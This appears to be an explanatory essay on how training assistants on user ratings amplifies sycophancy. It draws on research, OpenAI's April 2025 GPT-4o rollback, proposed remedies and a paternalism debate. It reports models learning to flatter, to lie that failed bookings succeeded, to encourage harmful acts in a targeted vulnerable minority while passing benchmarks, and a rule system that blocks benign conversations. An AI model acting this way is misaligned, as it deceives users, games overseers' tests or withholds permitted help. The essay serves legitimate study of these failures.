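More raters would not fix this, because their average score may not reflect what any of them thinks. Suppose one psychiatrist gives reply A a 5 for keeping an upset man talking, and two others give it a 2 for encouraging him to cut off his sister. The average is 3, which would suggest that the reply is mediocre, though none of the three thinks so. A company that records all three scores at least knows that most of its experts objected, and can look up why.

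## What happens when models are trained on these ratings?

Training an assistant on slightly biased ratings can produce a much larger bias in its replies. Suppose raters pick reply A, which tells the man he is right about his sister, over reply B, which offers sympathy and a question, 60% of the time. Before training, the assistant answers messages like his with an A-type reply 30% of the time and a B-type reply otherwise. The preference model gives A the higher score every time, so more training keeps raising A's share, even past 60%.

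### How a slight preference grows

The toy model's logistic rule gives A a score about 0.41 points higher than B's when raters prefer A 60% of the time, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Engineers usually reward the assistant for high scores but penalise it for drifting from its starting version. The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × 0.41), a factor of about 1.5 for each unit of β.

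| β | Share of A if raters pick it 60% of the time | Share of A if raters pick it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

When raters mildly prefer one kind of response, hard training makes the model give that kind almost every time. If the raters leaned slightly the other way, the same training would almost eliminate A, as the last column shows.

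Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Take all the replies an assistant might give to a message before training, and weight each by e^(βr), where r is its score. For any behaviour that a reply either has or lacks, the change in its share is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share of replies that show the behaviour before training, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of replies with and without it, and Z is the average weight of all replies. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the assistant never writes replies like A, p is 0 and there are no such replies for training to make more common.

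When β is small, training makes a behaviour more common if replies with it score higher on average than replies without it. When β is large, a few replies with very high scores can make it more common even if the average is lower. Suppose every balanced reply scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5%, which are beautifully written, score 4. Agreeing replies average only 0.2, so very light training makes them rarer. But at β = 1, their average weight is about 3.7, against 2.7 for balanced replies, so training makes them more common. A company that checked only average scores would expect them to become rarer.

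Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If raters' choices follow the logistic rule, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score, because a few firm rejections can outweigh many mild preferences for it. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative.

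Shapira and colleagues tested how often real preference models score agreement above correction, using factual questions on which the user suggests or presses for a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a preference model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The test used only questions with correct answers, and a question about a quarrel with a sister may not have one.

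### Do raters lean towards agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the early evidence. It analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choice when the others were equal.

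Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. But in the dinner example, even a preference of 56 to 44 would take A from 30% to 83% at β = 10.

The researchers also wrote replies to people who stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the explained correction less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so their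 own pride was not at stake.

Optimising replies against this preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 replies made a model less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model began to repeat users' mistakes about poems more often, and to slant its feedback on a text more often towards what the user already thought of it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't have been its only source.

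In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of openly available models to see where in training such behaviour appears. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had been trained further. The further training includes imitating example replies as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that preference labels are the cause.

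*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for flattery. The researchers graded how agreeable replies were in three sets of preference data and judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

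| Data | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Crowdworkers in the user's role | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. This is good news, but a model trained on many such cases might still learn that agreeing is generally rewarded.

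The last column covers the situation most like the man's quarrel with his sister. Chatbot Arena voters, who judged replies to their own messages, favoured agreement there by a wide margin, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable replies. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that labels would be more biased when the person who writes a message also rates the replies, partly because that person shares the misconception. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the data sets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who stood in for the user, also showed only a small preference for agreement. Nobody has tested the conjecture by having users and outsiders rate the same replies and then training a model on each set of ratings.

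### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and the additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The combined model also did well on the company's usual tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. A small number of users took part in an A/B test of the old and new versions, and they seemed to like the new one.

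The only warning came from staff who spend time talking to each model before its release. Some of them thought the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror their users, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

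By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI is much less sure of the cause of these events than of the events themselves. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed once they were combined. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs data likely amplified the shift, since user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier the same week, was less guarded and said the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

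This explanation is plausible and fits the mathematics of amplification. But OpenAI hasn't published a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from it. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. Their users were invented, but the result makes it harder to attribute the change to the thumbs signal alone.

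The A/B test could not have been an independent check on the thumbs signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether it has become more useful or just more flattering. The company's other tests didn't depend on users' approval, but none was designed to detect sycophancy.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied this danger the year before in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with the users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback. They then used the updated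 model in the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tried:

- Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them, and even gave advice on how to go about it.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
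- Users were undecided about something harmful, such as taking up smoking, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly even with extreme ones.

In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unlikely in real life. So for the first setting, the researchers also tested a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and advised everyone else properly. It could distinguish the two groups by their background descriptions, which might suggest, for example, that a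 user was gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target the minority when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

A small minority is enough because the model can treat different users differently. If it can recognise the 2%, it can win their approval by encouraging them without losing approval from the other 98%. Standard tests are unlikely to catch this behaviour because they rarely include such users. On existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with the 2% included scored the same as the original.

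The two remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about bookings and learn to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

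These users were all language models that the researchers had instructed to reward particular things. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a few users like this plausibly exist, and that repeating the training with real people would be expensive and might be unethical.

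### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has since tested the less dangerous part of this with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction that people can leave on replies from the company's assistant. They trained a preference model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a larger assistant on the predicted Love score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They gave the Love score no weight in the first version, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third.

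In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Only about one message in a thousand receives a Love, so the larger increase amounts to roughly three more Loves per 10,000 messages. Most visibly, the assistant became more positive and "bubbly". When the team trained too hard for Loves, the assistant learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

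Training on the Love score also lowered the other scores somewhat. Helpfulness fell further as the Love score's weight increased, while safety fell by similar amounts in both versions. The Love model sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people seldom send hearts after a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety score to counteract the effect. In OpenAI's account, a primary reward signal similarly limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal.

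The live test showed that training on reactions produces more hearts, but it did not show that anyone was better off. It also leaves open whether training on real feedback would lead an assistant to target vulnerable people, because it measured reactions and not how the assistant treated different kinds of user.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on Meta's production chatbots, concludes that models of user reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. They also often passed over an early clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer, so the models scored long answers higher than questions. That would count against reply B, which includes a question. The team still used predicted reactions to help rank candidate replies, a weaker use of the same signal.

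### A standard preference model that barely changed the rate

However, an experiment in Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of Claude suggests that training on preferences does not always make welcomed harms worse. The experiment tested how a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, handles disempowering replies, such as one that tells a user what to value when it could have helped the user decide.

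Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply. The researchers instructed a smaller model to behave badly, had it answer each conversation ten times, and kept the 360 conversations that drew the most disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 classified them. Finally, the preference model selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large groups of these replies, up to all 32.

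As the preference model had more replies to choose from, the share of disempowering replies among those it chose didn't rise substantially or fall much. If the model had favoured such replies, the share should have risen. The researchers also found that it behaved like neither of two artificial preference models, one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them.

The lack of an increase is evidence that preference training need not amplify every welcomed harm. Companies don't have to train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which in Claude's case were more favourable than average for conversations with disempowerment potential. Labels for honesty and harmlessness may cancel some of that bias. But the rate of disempowering replies didn't fall either, so the preference model wasn't correcting the problem. If half the replies to a message are disempowering,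 a group of 32 will almost always include one that isn't, and a preference model that reliably scored disempowering replies lower would pick it. This preference model often didn't, so a company relying on it would end up with roughly the same rate of disempowering replies as before.

The flat average across these 360 prompts may also hide opposite changes, since Shapira and colleagues found that selection increased agreement on some questions and reduced it on others. We also can't be certain that full reinforcement learning would have the same effect as selecting from 32 replies, because in the 2023 experiments one method increased mistakes about poems and the other reduced them.

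Sharma and colleagues caution that the prompts were synthetic and not representative of ordinary use. Their AI judge also sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, or because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what this preference model rewards than of how often Claude's users receive such replies.

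### When an AI judge's instructions reward agreement

Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes the rater's wish for approval, but the judge's instructions can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude Opus model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Although their request didn't mention sycophancy, the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

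The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on an AI judge's scores. For each of 20 values, one copy learned from instructions that emphasised the value and another from instructions that emphasised its opposite. After ten training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately only 0.34 percentage points more often than the copies trained to emphasise the opposites. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By then the gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at nearly 6 points.

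This directly shows a small bias growing during training, but the effect was modest. The copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% for a copy trained with neutral instructions, so most of the inappropriate agreement came from something else. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because a judge applying them was likely to favour sycophantic replies. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

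## What would make labels record these harms, and at what cost?

A company can rewrite its instructions for raters in an afternoon, but it first has to decide what their labels should record. The labels don't have to be perfect, since in the toy model most raters choose reply B over reply A once their ratings reflect more than a third of each reply's later effect. Researchers and companies have proposed six main remedies, which address different faults in how companies usually collect ratings.

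| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after the consequences | People rate before they know what will happen | Harms that people never discover |
| Follow-up surveys weeks later | The same, and harms that build up slowly | Which reply was responsible |
| Review of whole conversations | Raters judge one reply at a time | Facts outside the transcript |
| Labels for specific behaviours | The rating form has no place for the harm | Whether the behaviour did harm in this case |
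| Clinicians' rules | The same, and averages that hide rare, severe cases | Everyday cases outside the rules |
| Written standards that override approval | The reply changes the beliefs by which people judge it | Mistakes in the standard |

None of these ensures that the rater sees a better reply for comparison. A company can arrange that separately by having a person or another model write a reply like reply B for each comparison.

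### Rating after the consequences

Liang and colleagues call their remedy Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). It mainly changes when the rating takes place. In the shopping task, it works like this:

1. After asking the assistant about the products, the simulated customer picks one or buys nothing.
2. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have the required resolution.
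3. The customer, who now knows this, compares the service with that in another conversation. The choice becomes the preference label.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant told the customer. Researchers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has an 8K screen, the customer may expect more, but the simulated television will be no better, so lying no longer earns a reward.

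Customers using Llama-2-7B scored an average of −0.71 for their purchases after the model was trained on immediate ratings, and +0.18 after it was trained on hindsight ratings. The score was still +0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the consequences itself, so a fairly crude simulation can be enough.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

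| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company with only the first row could not have told the two assistants apart. The result is encouraging because the more honest assistant was almost as popular as the other before people learned the outcome, and much more popular afterwards. But the participants' pride did not depend on a television's resolution, and people may be less forgiving of honesty about their own behaviour.

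There is slight evidence that training a model only on shopping also affects how much it flatters users. On a benchmark that measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original Llama-3-8B scored 68.5%. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 70.0%, and hindsight training lowered it to 66.7%.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater can miss if the simulation stops too early. Suppose the benefit in each period lies between r₁ and r₂, and counts γ times as much as the benefit in the period before. A simulation of N periods then misjudges the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)(r₂ − r₁)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, this limit is 6.3 for 10 periods and 0.09 for 50. If a period is a week, a ten-week simulation could miss much of what the lonely student loses by neglecting her friends, while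 one of about a year would miss very little.

However, hindsight helps only if people learn of the harm. In the experiment, participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they never found out whether the assistant had talked them out of a suitable television. Similarly, the man who stops speaking to his sister won't see the reconciliation he missed.

People can also see the consequences and misread them. If reply A has convinced the man that his sister was bad for him, he will take a reminder that he hasn't spoken to her for a year as good news and rate the reply as highly as before. For the same reason, hindsight ratings would correct few labels in cases of delusion.

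A company could instead show the simulated consequences to an outside rater. But the simulation would have to portray the sister accurately, and the only description of her comes from her brother. A world model that treats his description as accurate may well predict that he will be happier without her. Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations with many stages will need other forms of hindsight.

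### Asking again weeks later

To follow up without a simulation, Anderson and colleagues propose asking users who have opted in how they are doing days or weeks later. The survey would combine established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with questions about the particular decision. Questions about users' lives can also reveal harms that they don't connect with the chatbot. The student, for example, can report how often she saw her friends this month without suspecting that her evening chats affected it.

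These surveys work well for comparing two versions of an assistant. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic model lowered social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations. A company that randomly assigned users to two versions would need about 400 completed surveys per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Even if only one user in 20 replied, that would take 8,000 invitations per version, which is not many for a large company. The comparison would still be misleading if one version made unhappy users less likely to reply.

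The same surveys make poor training labels. With an effect that small, the company could use one person's answer to guess which version she had used with only 54% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Her answer also covers weeks in which she may have had thirty conversations and changed jobs, so it is hard to tell which reply deserves the credit or blame. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem.

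Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Suppose this model predicts a well-being score of 5 when the man describes the dinner, and 3 once the assistant has sent reply A. The assistant then gets a reward of −2 right away. If the man's real score a month later is 2, the assistant gets another −1. The total of −3 is the real score minus the first prediction, whatever the model predicted in between. This method, called potential-based shaping, therefore gives earlier feedback without changing which conversation gets the highest total reward. It doesn't help the company decide what to measure.

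### Reading more and asking about specific behaviour

Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and an assistant that answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of them can keep the user from looking honestly at the relationship. A rater who reads the whole exchange can see this, and could also notice growing certainty based on weak evidence, or a user who needs the assistant for ordinary decisions. If the pattern runs across separate chats, the company has to link them for a rater to see it, which takes away some of the user's privacy.

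Labels for specific behaviours are cheaper because raters can often apply them to a single reply. Anderson and colleagues suggest recording whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. Raters rely less on their general impression when they check for these behaviours than when they choose the better reply.

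Imperfect labels can still change training, but they also penalize replies that do no harm. At w = 0.1 in the toy model, raters value reply A 1.4 points more than reply B. Suppose the company subtracts a penalty whenever raters flag a reply for endorsement, and they flag 60% of endorsing replies and 14% of others, as lay raters did in the study by Chi and colleagues. B then scores higher on average only if the penalty is more than about 3 points. At that penalty, harmless replies lose about 0.4 points on average through false flags. Deserved endorsement also loses as much as undeserved endorsement, so the assistant would be just as reluctant to side with a man whose sister really has belittled him since childhood.

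Researchers still have to check that these behaviours predict real outcomes. Surveys and behaviour labels are more useful together. A company could survey a few thousand people to learn which behaviours tend to precede worse outcomes, then have raters or AI judges look for those behaviours in millions of conversations.

### Clinicians' rules and their false alarms

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, turned clinical judgments into rules that a program can apply to every reply. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four:

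- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If the problem is at least moderately severe, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine it names.
- If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numerical target, but it may always validate the emotion.

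A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the exchange, a text search looks for an emergency number, and the program applies the rules to the results. Developers can trace each blocked reply to a rule and the facts behind it. When the language model can't answer a question, the program assumes the more dangerous answer.

This caution also affected replies to prompts that seemed harmless. Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 500 prompts about sensitive health subjects that most safety models on a panel had judged harmless. It blocked 16% of the replies and added a referral to another 73%, leaving only 11% unchanged. An earlier version had blocked 6%. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so most of the increase came from rewording the questions put to the language model.

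In a separate sample, the system blocked replies in 22 of 50 benign conversations, while an AI judge using the same rules blocked replies in 4. Each missed 2 of the 13 cases that needed a crisis resource, so the extra caution had no visible benefit there, though 13 cases are too few to be sure. The clinicians kept the policy of assuming the worst after seeing its drawbacks. Lyu and colleagues consider the system not ready for real users.

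The rules also cover few welcomed harms. No rule prohibits reply A, or agreeing with a woman that a parked van is spying on her.

### The costs of correcting too far

Even a much more accurate system would raise many false alarms, because the most serious conditions are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Axios. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag about 630 people with these signs and 10,000 without them, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

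The harm from flagging a conversation depends on what the assistant does next. If it refuses to continue, about sixteen people lose a useful conversation for every person the detector correctly identifies, and that person may lose someone to talk to. If the assistant only offers an ordinary explanation or asks a question, a false alarm does little harm. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a nudge, moving on to a challenge, and suggesting outside help when the stakes are higher.

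An assistant can also follow every rule and still seem cold. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold, and that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants rated the version told to judge claims on their merits lowest for respect. People who feel lectured may turn to a more flattering chatbot.

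Anthropic worries that a crude rule could affect more than the conversations it covers. If the company trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Claude might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. This is a prediction, not a measured result, but the conflict is real because a referral can protect a company even when it doesn't help the person, who may have already tried three therapists.

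There is much less evidence about these drawbacks than about the appeal of flattery. Lyu and colleagues counted blocked replies to stored messages, so their results can't show how many people in distress would call a crisis line after a refusal and how many would close the window. However, GPT-5.5's replies to the simulated users in Aquilina and colleagues' study suggest that coldness is avoidable.

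### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in writing

If a reply has changed what a person believes, that person's ratings may never reveal the harm. A company then needs a standard that doesn't depend on the person's approval.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and regards excessive caution as a real drawback.

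OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document's core as a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the February 2025 rules as a user-level rule, which is a default that users can change. This fits with customizability being one of that version's three core principles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

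OpenAI later added stricter guidance on dependence. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes the company's Jason Wolfe announcing a section, "Respect real-world ties", that discourages patterns that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance. Neither developers nor users can override the section, because it is at root level. Under these rules, a user could ask ChatGPT for extravagant praise but could not make it encourage her to give up her friends. The same update covers possible delusions and mania, and tells models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs.

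OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Search Engine Journal. These tests are useful, but they measure what the chatbot writes, and a user can become dependent on a chatbot that never encourages dependence.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is qualitative. That addresses the decision it had got wrong. The company planned an optional early-testing phase to collect feedback from users. Their detailed comments could help, but their thumbs-ups would be as likely as other users' to miss harms they welcome.

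Users' approval can also influence the standard itself. Naftiko's unofficial summary, *OpenAI Model Spec*, describes the spec as a document that OpenAI will keep updating based on feedback and its experience serving users. If many people complain that ChatGPT has become less supportive, OpenAI has to work out whether they miss its sympathy or its endorsement before it relaxes a rule.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, so measurements by outsiders are especially valuable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, but the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested usually fell short on emotional dependence, even when clearly told not to create it. Neither study isolates the effect of a written standard.

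### Is it paternalism to overrule a satisfied user?

Suppose the man knows that reply A is one-sided, but he has had a miserable evening and wants somebody to take his side. Adults can buy alcohol, horoscopes and bad novels without proving that these improve their lives. A company that trains its assistant to withhold the comfort he wants is claiming to know better than he does, based on one message about his family.

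The company can't appeal to a consensus of experts either, since even the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had different priorities. Its own interests may also lead it to describe a policy as protecting users' well-being when the policy mainly protects the company from lawsuits, or to decide that a healthy amount of use is the amount that keeps people subscribing. A large AI company can influence how millions of people live, and most of them will never read its standards.

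In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Anthropic for leaving ethical terms undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law. This would limit the company's discretion over matters such as privacy, but it would not settle how far an assistant should take a man's side after a quarrel.

The objection is right that companies may misjudge what is good for people, but approval is not a neutral alternative. A company that trains on thumbs-ups has also chosen a standard, namely how people feel just after reading a reply. The man never agreed to that standard, and he may not know that it shaped the answer he got.

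Reply B also leaves him free to cut off his sister and to ask the assistant for help with the message. Anthropic's constitution treats a disagreement about code similarly, with Claude voicing its concerns and then respecting the user's wishes. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, argues that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic", and that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring. Paternalism usually means interfering with a person's choices, and an assistant hardly does that by declining to vouch for a story it can't check.

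The quarrel also affects the sister, who never agreed to this. An adult's right to choose comfort for himself is a weaker defence of a reply that may estrange him from her.

A common defence of overriding people's approval is that they would endorse the override on reflection. The 54.6% of participants who preferred the sycophantic model after trying all three had little time to reflect, and they knew the alternatives but not the effects on their friendships, so their preference may not be evidence against this defence.

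They apparently also had no warm option that didn't take sides, because the neutral model avoided validating language. Such a model should be possible, since soothing and endorsement hardly went together in the replies that Chi and colleagues studied. If most people preferred this model to the sycophantic one, much of the conflict between approval and welfare would disappear. If they still chose the sycophantic model after learning about its effects, a company that overruled them could no longer claim to be giving them what they really wanted.

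Anderson and colleagues propose offering users at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being, and a choice of three roles: a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks the problem through with them, and a coach who challenges them when it matters. The assistant would briefly justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or change its role. This would clearly help the 45% who did not pick the sycophantic model. It would do less for the majority who did, and probably least for people convinced that only their chatbot understands them. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, so offering a choice doesn't relieve the company of responsibility for the default.

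People may also want different things at different times. The man might choose the coach on a quiet Sunday and switch to the concierge on the night of the quarrel. A company could protect his calmer choice by delaying any change until the next day, but that would limit his control over the choice, and giving him that control is supposed to address the objection that the company is being paternalistic.

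Disclosure better addresses the suspicion that companies will serve themselves. Anderson and colleagues want companies to publish what each mode is optimised for and how its behaviour changes between updates. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't check what it optimises for without access to its training signals and results. Disclosure alone does little to protect individual users, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions.

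The paternalism objection is strongest for the lonely student, because her evenings with the chatbot mainly affect her own life. If a company limited her to half an hour a night, it would be deciding how she should live based on small average effects in other people. It could much more easily justify training the chatbot not to plead with her to stay. That would remove a pressure the company's own product creates, and she could still talk for as long as she liked.
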